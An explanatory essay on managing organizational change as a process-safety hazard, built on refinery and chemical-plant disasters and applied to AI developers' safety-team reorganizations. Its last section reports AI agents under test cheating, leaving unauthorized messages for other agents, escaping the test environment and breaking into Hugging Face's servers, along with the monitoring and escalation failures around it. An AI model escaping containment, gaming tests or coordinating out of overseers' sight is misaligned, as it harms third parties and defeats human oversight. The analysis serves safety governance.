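# Managing organizational change as a process-safety hazard, and its relevance to AI developers

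## How changes in an organization can cause a major accident

Process safety is the part of industrial safety that deals with rare, catastrophic events, such as fires, explosions and large releases of toxic or flammable material at refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Specialists distinguish it from personal safety, which deals with the falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. One of the main tools of process safety is management of change (MOC), a written procedure that requires a company to assess the safety of a proposed change and have someone approve it before making it. Companies first used MOC for equipment, materials and operating procedures. After several major accidents, investigators and industry bodies argued that staff cuts, mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts need the same review.

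An early case is the fire of 21 September 1992 at Hickson & Welch, a chemical manufacturer in Castleford, England. A former inspector for the British safety regulator, writing in Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, knows of no earlier accident report that discusses the link between organizational change and a major accident. Workers were raking sludge out of a distillation vessel that nobody had opened for cleaning since 1961. They had steamed the sludge for about three hours to soften it, and the sludge, which was full of unstable compounds, began to heat itself. A jet of flame burst from the access hole, cut through a control building and struck the main office block, killing five employees.

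The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described the company's management in *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994). Until August 1991, each small plant had its own plant manager, with supervisors underneath. A reorganization abolished the plant managers and made senior operatives, now called team leaders, responsible for coordinating production. They reported to an area manager. The area manager responsible for this vessel oversaw more than 70 people and also had to manage maintenance, which another department had previously handled. Several area managers had already raised their problems with senior management. The team leaders in this area started in their posts two weeks before the fire. The one who signed the day's work permits had not worked on the plant for ten years and had received no refresher training.

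That morning the area manager was dealing with several other problems, and an assistant was away on holiday. The manager assumed the sludge was stable tar and ordered the steam without asking for a sample. The thermometer that was meant to help limit the temperature was above the sludge, so it measured the air instead.

Sources differ on how much the reorganization contributed to the fire. The area manager had over 30 years at the factory and had once run this plant, so the company had not simply put a novice in charge. The plant's operating procedures were old, and nobody had revised them after a change to the process in 1988. The coroner's jury listed thirteen contributory factors, and the reorganization is not among them; the nearest is poor communication between operatives and management. HSE later blamed the reorganization more firmly. Its 2003 guidance for employers, *Organisational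 change and major accident hazards*, attributed the use of inexperienced team leaders under an overworked manager directly to the reorganization. The IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, likewise counts poorly managed organizational change among the root causes. The 1994 findings support the more modest conclusion that the reorganization determined who planned the job and how much time they had for it, and that a proper hazard assessment would have prevented the fire anyway.

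### Why MOC began with equipment

Management of change (MOC) developed around changes to physical equipment such as pipes and valves, and the reorganization at Hickson & Welch involved no such change. The 1974 disaster at Flixborough, also in England, followed the kind of change MOC suits. Engineers there removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass. About two months later the bypass ruptured, and the explosion killed 28 workers, though HSE leaves open that a fire on a neighboring pipe caused the rupture. Engineers can calculate whether a bypass like that will hold, but they have no equivalent calculation for the loss of a plant manager.

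Similarly, the American Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has enforced since 1992, requires MOC for chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities but does not mention staffing. In 2001 the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, published *Management of Change*. It examined two accidents from 1998, one of which killed six people as they opened a drum of hot petroleum residue, and asked companies to extend MOC to abnormal situations and departures from normal operation. MOC was extended to reorganizations later because, according to HSE's 2003 guidance, companies understood the effects of organizational change less well than those of other changes and lacked a generally accepted method for assessing it.

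The gap matters because many safeguards consist of a person doing something. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body that publishes guidelines, ranks passive safeguards, such as keeping less of a dangerous substance on site, as the most reliable, followed by automatic shutdown systems and then procedures that depend on people. A plant that relies on such procedures can lose a safeguard when it loses an experienced operator, a second person in the control room or an engineer available by phone, even though the drawings of the plant stay the same.

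### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For three hours they fed flammable liquid into a distillation tower while none flowed out, and a faulty instrument gave them the wrong level. The tower had no automatic shutdown for high level. It overfilled, relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a disposal drum with a stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, everyone killed was in or around contractors' trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the unit.

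The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) examines organizational changes made well before the accident. The refinery had belonged to Amoco, which merged with BP at the start of 1999. Amoco had managed safety centrally, through a corporate process safety group that reported to a senior vice president and wrote standards for all the refineries. BP dismantled that structure, passed most of the work down to its business units, and replaced the group with voluntary committees that mainly shared good practice informally. Former Amoco refineries kept using the old engineering specifications, but nobody updated them any more. The refinery lost a group of specialists outside its own chain of command who had the standing to tell its managers that something was unacceptable.

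Company policy called for replacing drums with open stacks with a flare, which burns off the vapor. Attempts to remove the drums had already failed in 1991, when Amoco's central organization still existed, so the later loss of that organization does not by itself explain why the open stack remained.

The reporting lines inside the site changed next. From 2001 to 2004 BP ran the refinery and four neighboring chemical plants as one complex, and pooled their safety departments in a shared-services group. The process safety specialists, who led the hazard studies and oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 MOC reviews a year, no longer reported to the head of the refinery. An extra layer of management now separated them from the person who could delay a startup or find money for a repair. In 2004 BP dissolved the complex and moved the specialists again, into a new department with a new manager.

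Meanwhile, the refinery had nine plant managers from 1997 on, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed the site weeks before the explosion told its leaders that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time. Such turnover can weaken an important safeguard, follow-through on known problems. A 2002 study had warned of a possible major incident and found many inspections overdue, and by the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. Turnover probably added to the backlog, since each new manager inherited commitments made by someone else, but money was also short.

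In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after a decade of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. The Texas City refinery cut its fixed costs by 23.2 percent. Its managers cut maintenance, engineering and inspection staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings, and they merged two control-room jobs into one. Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 percent in a year. On the day of the accident, none of the instruments that showed the level in the tower worked properly, and the control-room operator was working a 29th consecutive 12-hour shift.

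The training cuts are the change most directly linked to the explosion. Between 1998 and 2004, BP reduced the training department from 28 staff to eight and its budget from $2.8 million to $1.4 million. (These figures cover BP's whole South Houston complex; about 60 percent of the money and staff went to Texas City.) In 1999 the refinery also agreed to drop, for the "short term", all training that OSHA did not require. Computer courses replaced classroom teaching. They suited memorizing facts, but an operator needs to be able to diagnose a fault when a tower behaves strangely. The department asked for simulators but did not get them because of the cost. BP never taught its control-room operators about the danger of overfilling a tower, or the importance of comparing what goes into one with what comes out. We can't know whether the larger department of 1998 would have taught them this, but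 the smaller one had little capacity to do so.

Before the explosion, the figures that managers watched showed nothing wrong, and the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average. BP took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was in order, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). BP set up this panel, usually called the Baker Panel, at the CSB's urging.

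### Five pathways

Other industries have had the same type of accident. In *Organisational Change Management*, Tait and Whitehead (2017) reviewed six, including one on an oil platform and one involving a military aircraft, and found that badly managed organizational change preceded each. Most of what went wrong followed five pathways, and a single reorganization can create several of them at once.

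When people leave a site, they take knowledge with them. Every site has skills, working relationships and routines that nobody has written down, and HSE warns that a company will lose them unless it deliberately captures them. In 1992 Esso moved the experienced engineers at its Longford gas plant in Australia to Melbourne, and it later reduced the number of supervisors. Operators ran the plant without the engineers on site for six years. In 1998 a vessel fractured, and the explosion and fires killed two workers. The official inquiry concluded that the accident happened because operators and supervisors did not know enough about the plant. This kind of loss can stay hidden for a long time because routine work does not require the missing knowledge.

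An organizational change can also leave nobody responsible for a task. When Britain privatized its railways, one company took over the track, others ran the trains, and contractors did the maintenance. People knew that rails near Hatfield suffered from metal fatigue, but nobody installed the replacements, and in 2000 a derailment there killed four people. At the Paks nuclear power station in Hungary, managers contracted out fuel cleaning, and the reactor's operations staff never reviewed the procedures. In 2003, thirty fuel assemblies overheated.

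Reorganization can also overload staff, so that someone is still responsible for a task but has no time to do it. According to HSE, overloaded staff are likely to skip plant checks or rush shift handovers, and to make more mistakes as they tire. The uranium plant at Tokaimura in Japan restructured under commercial pressure a year before its 1999 accident. A small crew got more work and night shifts, and then lost its most experienced member to ill health. The remaining workers, under pressure to finish, poured far too much uranium solution straight into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction.

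Independent challenge weakens when the people whose job is to object lose rank, numbers or access to decision-makers. In the clearest case, Texas City, the Baker Panel (quoted by the CSB) wrote of "a number of weak process safety voices" at BP. Jack Philley, a process safety specialist also cited by the CSB, expects downsizing to push a company toward minimum compliance, with less internal auditing. This pathway is harder to detect than the others because the cut that creates a hazard may also remove the auditor who would have reported it.

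Finally, a reorganization distracts people while it is under way. At Hickson & Welch, the restructuring interrupted a program to improve accident investigation and the analysis of hazardous tasks. Britain's Ministry of Defence went through years of cuts and restructuring after 1998, and in 2006 one of its Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the upheaval had drawn attention and resources away from safety. HSE points out that even a plan to shrink the workforce usually adds work during the transition, because people have to learn new roles and write new procedures. The distraction should end once the new arrangement settles down, but at Texas City the next change tended to arrive first. The Baker Panel found that head office had burdened all five of BP's US refineries with so many well-meant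 programs that staff suffered from "initiative overload".

### How strong is the causal evidence?

Accident investigations can show how a reorganization leads to an explosion, but not how often this happens, because investigators do not study refineries that merged, cut staff and then ran safely for twenty years. The CSB, HSE and Tait and Whitehead argue from accidents and from the judgment of experienced engineers. None of them reports a study that compares organizations or measures how far turnover or downsizing raises the risk of a major accident.

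The CSB wrote in its chapter on safety culture that poorly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts "greatly increased the risk of catastrophic incidents". In its chapter on regulation, it claimed only that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of such changes, which is easier to defend. Several of the refinery's troubles predated the merger. Its fixed costs fell by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, and another tower in the same unit overflowed in 1994. With so many overlapping changes and so much neglect, nobody can say which of them the refinery could have withstood. A review would not have guaranteed safety either, since BP did review the merging of the control-room jobs and then failed to carry out the recommendations.

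Esso had not assessed the risks of its reorganization before the Longford accident, although its own rules required it to. The commission that investigated the accident thought an assessment might have exposed weaknesses in training and operator knowledge, but it called the link between the missing assessment and the accident "hard to evaluate" (quoted in Human Factors 101).

The closest comparison is the Baker Panel's review of all five of BP's US refineries. The panel made its assessment in 2006, after the explosion, and determining the cause was outside its charter. It found serious weaknesses at every refinery, but also large differences between them. Cherry Point had a very open and trusting relationship between managers and workers, and Carson had a generally good one, but BP had not established such a relationship at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Four of the five refineries had come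 to BP through mergers, so at least one of the better two had been through a merger. This counts against any simple claim that mergers make refineries dangerous. It is consistent with the narrower claim that the outcome depends on what a company does to its safeguards during a merger, which the company can examine in advance.

A 2002 study of Texas City had advised BP to conduct management-of-change (MOC) reviews of changes to its people and organization. The site's director had ordered the study, and executives in London saw it.

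## How an organizational change is reviewed, and where reviews fail

BP could have used published guidance for such a review, which is usually called management of organizational change (MOOC). The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998) had already set out an eight-step method for American plants, and in 2003 HSE published a guidance sheet, CHIS7, for British ones. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), a guide for energy companies, also lists many ways reviews go wrong.

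HSE asks companies to assess separately whether the new organization will be safe once it is in place and whether the site will stay safe during the transition. A sound plan for a smaller crew can still leave a plant at greater risk for months if experienced people leave before their successors finish training.

### Deciding what needs a review

A company can review an organizational change only if someone recognizes it as one. In an example from the Energy Institute, managers treat a move as a simple relocation, although it separates technicians from the team they work with. The institute's guide has a checklist of 18 kinds of change that managers can go through at routine safety meetings.

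The CCPS's 2013 book, *Guidelines for Managing Process Safety Risks During Organizational Change*, sorts changes into five types: working conditions, such as a new shift pattern; personnel, such as the retirement of an experienced engineer; task allocation, such as combining two field operators' jobs; hierarchy, such as removing a layer of supervisors; and policy, such as a budget cut or a new rule on outsourcing. The 1998 guide dealt mainly with which jobs inside one plant would disappear, merge or gain duties. The CCPS categories are broader, covering a new shift pattern, which leaves every job title unchanged, and a single retirement, which few people would call a reorganization. The book also covers a standard for the whole corporation, whereas the 1998 guide addressed the safety manager of a single site.

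The Energy Institute suggests screening changes into four levels, which determine how much assessment each change needs. Major changes include outsourcing a safety-critical function (one whose failure could allow a major accident) and cutting staff by 10 percent. These need a formal written assessment, peer review, consultation with staff and approval by directors. A significant change, such as making one of two safety-critical posts redundant, needs nearly the same treatment. For a minor change, such as a revised procedure, a local manager can work through a checklist. An insignificant change needs no assessment.

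Screening can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a company may classify the merger of two jobs as a minor change and leave it to a team leader, even though the two people in those jobs are the only ones on site with the right qualifications. The team leader can then combine the jobs but lacks the authority to insist on keeping a second qualified person.

HSE wants a sponsor above the people who do the assessment, a senior and highly influential manager who makes sure that the safety side of the change gets enough time and money. Without a sponsor, companies tend to delegate safety to people who have no influence, or to raise it only after making the main decisions. The sponsor also leads the later reviews of how the change turned out.

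### Is the new organization safe?

The basic method is task mapping. Reviewers list everyone the change affects, in both the old and the proposed organization, and record each person's tasks, the skills each task requires and the time it takes. These tasks include work outside the person's main duties, such as a role in the emergency team. Reviewers then compare the two organizations to find tasks that nobody would take over, people who need training, workloads that would grow too large, and tasks that one person would have to do at the same time.

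Job descriptions are a poor basis for mapping tasks. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024), guidance from a California county with several refineries, tells companies to list the actual tasks instead. HSE wants the people who do the work to take part in the mapping, because they know how the work is really done. At Hickson & Welch, a map of the plant managers' tasks would probably have shown how much work the reorganization was moving to the area manager.

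Mapping works best for routine work. For emergencies, HSE recommends a scenario assessment, in which reviewers check whether the proposed organization could handle each foreseeable upset. Contra Costa Health suggests listing every task in an emergency in order, with the time each takes. Reviewers might then find that an operator has to run up to the fifth deck to turn a valve, down to the first deck to turn another, and back up to check a level, all within a few minutes. That sequence would be impossible even if the total workload for the shift looked reasonable.

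The harm from lost expertise can stay hidden, as it did at Longford. In an example from the Energy Institute, a company cuts its specialist engineers and sees no problem for two years, until a rare fault occurs. Managers who demand early evidence of harm will therefore dismiss valid concerns. The institute advises reviewers to judge a risk by its possible consequences as well as its likelihood, and to accept that they may have no observed failure to cite.

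A company that outsources work can lose the ability to tell whether the contractor is doing it well. HSE says the company must remain an "intelligent customer", with enough technical competence of its own to judge the work, and must have a plan in case the contractor cannot deliver.

People who designed a reorganization are badly placed to assess it because they may be enthusiastic about it, or under pressure from a parent company or a budget. HSE therefore recommends that independent experts, from inside or outside the company, review the plans and the assessments. The Energy Institute describes how such reviews fail in practice. Managers who have spent months on a plan feel that the effort must have been worthwhile, and take objections as attacks from outsiders. Some think that managing change means winning staff over, so they consult the workforce only after the plan is settled. Consulting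 early is also risky because frightened employees may resign, and the institute offers no simple solution to this.

Contra Costa Health allows managers to remove a post even if the review team concludes that doing so would be unsafe. However, the documents must show that the decision contradicts the team's findings, so there is a record that managers were warned.

### Is the transition safe?

The order of events matters most. The Energy Institute wants a company to train operators before it removes their supervisor, and to test whether a smaller crew can carry out the emergency procedures before it cuts the crew. Its guide recommends "hold points", at which the change stops until someone has verified that the necessary safeguards work. HSE tells companies to set criteria in advance, including levels of competence, for deciding when the new organization can "go live". The Chemical Manufacturers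 Association compared this step to the safety review a plant does before starting up new equipment.

The Energy Institute allows some safeguards to develop during the change, because people can learn certain skills only by doing the new job. How far to allow this depends on how critical the skill is and how quickly people can learn it. This is sensible, but a company in a hurry could use it to justify postponing too many safeguards.

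To know whether safety is getting worse after a change, managers need measurements from before it. A backlog of 200 overdue inspections, for example, is a warning if there were 80 before the reorganization, but means little without that earlier figure. HSE prefers measures of how well a company is controlling its risks, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to accident counts, which come too late. The Energy Institute adds unfilled safety-critical posts and the number of "singletons", experts whom nobody else can replace.

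HSE expects some effects to appear six months to a year after the change, and tells companies to be ready to reverse a decision, "however uncomfortable this might be". Contra Costa Health recommends a follow-up evaluation within a year, ideally with some of the original reviewers. The Energy Institute's example of the missing engineers suggests that a single evaluation after one year would miss some of the worst problems.

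### The control room at Texas City

The Texas City refinery did review some of its staffing changes. In 1999 it merged two control-room jobs, so that one operator ran two units, including the isomerization unit that later exploded. In 2001 it gave the same operator a third unit. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes an MOC review of each step. (The CSB wrote in 2025 that the refinery had conducted no such reviews for staff reductions, which is too sweeping in light of its own earlier report.)

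BP's assessors timed the operator's tasks and found that running all three units steadily took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, or 87.5 percent of the time. A startup or an upset takes much more work. The CSB cites a study in which workload more than doubled during upsets. As an illustration, doubling the Texas City figure gives:

2 × 87.5 percent = 175 percent

In each hour of such an upset, the operator would have 105 minutes of work to do. The real figure could be lower because some routine tasks can wait, and the study did not measure this control room. But the operator had only seven or eight minutes to spare in an hour, so even a much smaller increase would have been too much for one person.

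In 1999 the reviewers recommended an additional control-room operator to help with "critical transitions" during planned startups and shutdowns, but did not define the term. Reviewers in 2001 called for two operators at any planned startup or shutdown. The refinery's startup procedure provided a second operator only for certain activities, which did not include starting the section that exploded. In November 2004 a supervisor emailed managers that the three units needed two operators to run safely, particularly during upsets.

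Other actions from the 2001 review were also poorly followed up. One, to consider requiring a supervisor on shift for startups, was due in December 2001 and still open when the CSB reported in 2007. Another was to introduce a simulator or regular "gun drills", in which a crew talks through its response to an emergency. Auditors found no drill program in 2003 or 2004, yet the refinery's records listed the action as complete, dated 24 days after the 2003 audit.

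On the morning of the explosion, the day supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit took over. The lead operator, who could also run the control board, was organizing contractors and training two new operators. A second control-room operator would have had the same faulty level instruments and limited training, but might have noticed that the reading for liquid entering the unit was high while the reading for liquid leaving it, shown on a separate screen, was near zero. A review protects a plant only if someone completes the actions it calls for, and in this case the most important action was left undone for years.

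### What the law requires

After the explosion, the CSB recommended that OSHA amend the PSM standard to require MOC reviews of organizational changes that may affect process safety. It specified mergers and reorganizations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. Few companies could probably be relied on to do this voluntarily. In a 2002 survey cited in the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), only 44 percent of chemical processing companies assessed organizational change in their MOC programs.

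OSHA replied that the standard already covered such changes, and promised guidance for its inspectors. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement programs, explains that an organizational change triggers a review if it leads to a change in one of the five items that the standard lists, such as equipment or procedures. If a company has too few operators left to follow the operating procedures, it must change the procedures and review that change. A deep cut to a maintenance budget can also trigger a review if it forces the plant to inspect equipment less often. Changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance do not trigger a review.

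The CSB wants a possible effect on process safety to be enough to require a review, while OSHA looks for an effect on one of the five items. When BP dismantled Amoco's corporate process safety group, it weakened oversight of the refineries without immediately changing any equipment or procedure at Texas City. A company in the same position today could argue that OSHA's memorandum does not cover such a change.

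The CSB also objected to OSHA answering with a memorandum, which an agency can withdraw far more easily than a rule adopted after public comment. A company could also contest a citation by arguing that the standard never gave it fair warning. The CSB rated the response unacceptable in July 2013. The rating was unchanged in March 2025, when this was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open.

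In one useful provision of the memorandum, though, Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when a company has reviewed a change in response to a known hazard but has not taken the necessary safety actions in time. This is close to what happened in the Texas City control room.

OSHA has made little progress on the standard itself. It requested information on modernizing the standard in December 2013, convened a small-business panel in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022 (OSHA, *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*). In September 2025 it moved the revision to its list of long-term actions (J. J. Keller, *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda*, 2025), where it remains in the 2026 agenda (J. J. Keller, *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*).

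Some local and state rules go further. Contra Costa County requires a review before a permanent change to staffing or responsibilities in operations, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. It counts any staffing change lasting more than 90 days as permanent, and it also requires a review of temporary arrangements for a strike. Companies must consult employees and their representatives, and Contra Costa Health distinguishes consulting them from merely informing them.

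California's statewide refinery rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, took effect in October 2017. A refinery must have a team assess any change lasting more than 90 days that reduces staffing or job classifications, alters shift length, or increases employees' responsibilities by 15 percent or more. The refinery manager or a deputy must certify that the assessment is accurate. In Washington State, the Administrative Code's *Management of organizational change* covers nearly the same changes.

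These triggers do not include mergers or budget cuts, so a refinery could halve its inspection budget without an assessment as long as staffing, shifts and duties stayed the same. Another section of the California rule sets deadlines for corrective actions and limits a company's freedom to reject recommendations. It covers reviews including hazard analyses, accident investigations and audits, but not assessments of organizational change, even though follow-up was what failed at Texas City.

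An oil industry association sued over the California rule in 2019, and the state agreed in a settlement to amend it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposes new terms for employee participation, under which a refinery that has given notice of a review could go ahead even if the employees' representative did not take part. The proposal would not change the section on organizational change. The state set a hearing for January 15, 2026, and the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* gives no effective date for the amendments.

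British nuclear licensing is the strictest of these systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to each site's license, and breaking one is a criminal offense. ONR's *LC 36* sets out the condition on organizational capability, which requires a site to maintain adequate financial and human resources and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. HSE, then the nuclear regulator, explained in 2003 that a site must submit its most significant changes for agreement beforehand, with a documented case that it will control the risks during and after the change. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) covers the "nuclear baseline", a description each site keeps of the structure, staff and skills it needs. Reviewers can compare a proposal with the baseline instead of working out from memory who does what.

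In Britain, a regulator can stop a major nuclear reorganization before it happens. In California, a company manager approves a reorganization. At most American chemical plants, oversight depends on whether an inspector can later connect a reorganization to a change in the plant.

### Paperwork and trivial changes

Such reviews can turn into paperwork, as they did at Texas City, where the refinery had the forms, the recommendations and a record of completion. The best remedy is to tie approval to something a person can observe. For a staff cut, the Energy Institute suggests watching the smaller crew perform its safety-critical tasks in an emergency exercise. Hold points help with actions that a company finishes once, such as training. But managers have to keep providing a second operator at every startup for years after the review team has disbanded, so someone also needs to check before each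 startup that the second operator is there.

Little direct evidence shows that requiring reviews reduces accidents. The California Department of Industrial Relations reports that refinery safety has improved significantly since its 2017 rule, but that rule introduced many requirements at once. The department also says that refineries still have significant upsets.

A second worry is that every staffing move could trigger a review, leaving too little attention for the important reviews. The 90-day and 15-percent thresholds are meant to prevent this, as is screening, which Contra Costa Health recommends but does not require. HSE suggests keeping a permanent register of who does which safety-related tasks, so that a small change needs only a quick check instead of a new investigation.

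California's section on organizational change sets a threshold of a 15 percent increase in someone's responsibilities but does not explain how to measure it, and a company could make two increases of 10 percent without assessing either. The Energy Institute is inconsistent about who should judge small changes. Its screening table lets local managers approve them, while the accompanying text calls for a safety committee or another independent person to assess them. Independent assessment is better, because the manager who wants a change is the person most likely to call it minor. A committee that sees all the small changes can also notice when several affect the same people, which a manager reviewing a single change would miss.

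## Team closures, departures and reassigned work at AI developers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has closed, merged or divided several of its safety teams since 2024. These changes are better documented than any other AI developer's, partly because former staff have spoken publicly about them. An AI developer's safety-critical tasks include testing whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, watching what models do during training, and stopping a test that has gone wrong. As at a refinery, task mapping can be used to identify which of these tasks a reorganization moved and who does them now.

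### Safety teams at OpenAI since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike complained on leaving that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. It is unclear who, if anyone, inherited the promised computing power. At Texas City, it was similarly unclear who had inherited the commitments of earlier managers.

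In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, resigned after more than six years. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brundage did not think the company was ready for it, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, so OpenAI lost an internal critic along with the team. It had already lost some independent challenge on its board in November 2023, when three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats as the company fired and quickly rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

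By February 2026 OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but promoting the mission is different from testing or monitoring models, so the closure probably left no safety-critical task without an owner.

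The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, lasted longer but often changed leaders. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, then moved him to other work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and later left the post. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival developer, to lead the team.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would let safety work influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a head of Preparedness.

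None of these news reports mentions a safety assessment of any of the changes. OpenAI may have done such assessments privately, but outsiders cannot check whether it reassigned every task.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and the newspaper did not withdraw its report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the new arrangement is undisputed. OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior researchers, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom report to Jain. Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

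Like OpenAI, BP moved the people who assess a danger closer to the people whose work creates it. It dismantled Amoco's central process safety group and passed most of the work to its business units. However, BP replaced the group with voluntary committees, while OpenAI's subject leaders share a manager who can hold them to a common standard.

The reporting line above Jain is a closer parallel to Texas City, where BP put an extra layer of management above its safety specialists. OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive who is also responsible for research. Critics quoted by The Next Web think this gives the teams less leverage to delay or block a product.

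Dividing the work by subject can also leave gaps. A model that broke into other companies' computers to get more computing power for its own training would concern both the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader. Each might expect the other to act, and Jain would have to notice if neither did.

There is a reasonable case for the new structure. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that assessors who work beside the engineers are closer to the models. Having a central group also does not guarantee safety, since Amoco had one and still left the open stack in place at Texas City.

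OpenAI also showed in August that it could still pause development over safety. It rated an unreleased model called Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk and paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Its Preparedness Framework for safety had committed it to "halt further development" at this level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

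The pause is only modest evidence that the new structure works. It came weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, when a pause was unusually easy to justify, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The structure would face a harder test if one of the subject leaders gave a warning just before a launch, with no recent accident to support it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

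The July merger and the division of the Preparedness work came too late to have started the agents' misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorized message for other agents on May 12, and an agent reached the internet without permission on May 26. The 2024 closures came early enough to have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did.

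OpenAI cites technical causes. Its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which encouraged the agents to try increasingly risky methods. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither company had been through OpenAI's reorganizations. This suggests that some causes are common to these developers, such as models becoming too capable for the environments built to contain them.

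Organization matters more in explaining why nobody stopped the agents sooner. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorized message board and saw agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the immediate faults fixed, and the tests resumed. By July 11, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until July 20.

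The lack of an owner is clearer in this case than in any of the team closures. People noticed the warning in May, but apparently nobody had the job of working out what it meant and telling whoever could stop the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A scenario assessment could have raised these questions earlier, for example by covering who would hear if an agent reached the internet on a Saturday night and whether that person could stop the test.

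OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, though it was already using them elsewhere. These AI monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That comparison is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

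The New York Times published a more critical account in September. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

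OpenAI's account and the newspaper's account point to different remedies. Better escalation rules should help if the warning in May got lost between teams. They won't be enough if executives read a warning and put the release date first, because the next warning will go to the same people. Both accounts could be true, since they seem to concern different warnings.

Outside investigators could not settle this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to analyze the incident but limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). The observation in May, the alert in June and the employees' emails all fall outside that period.

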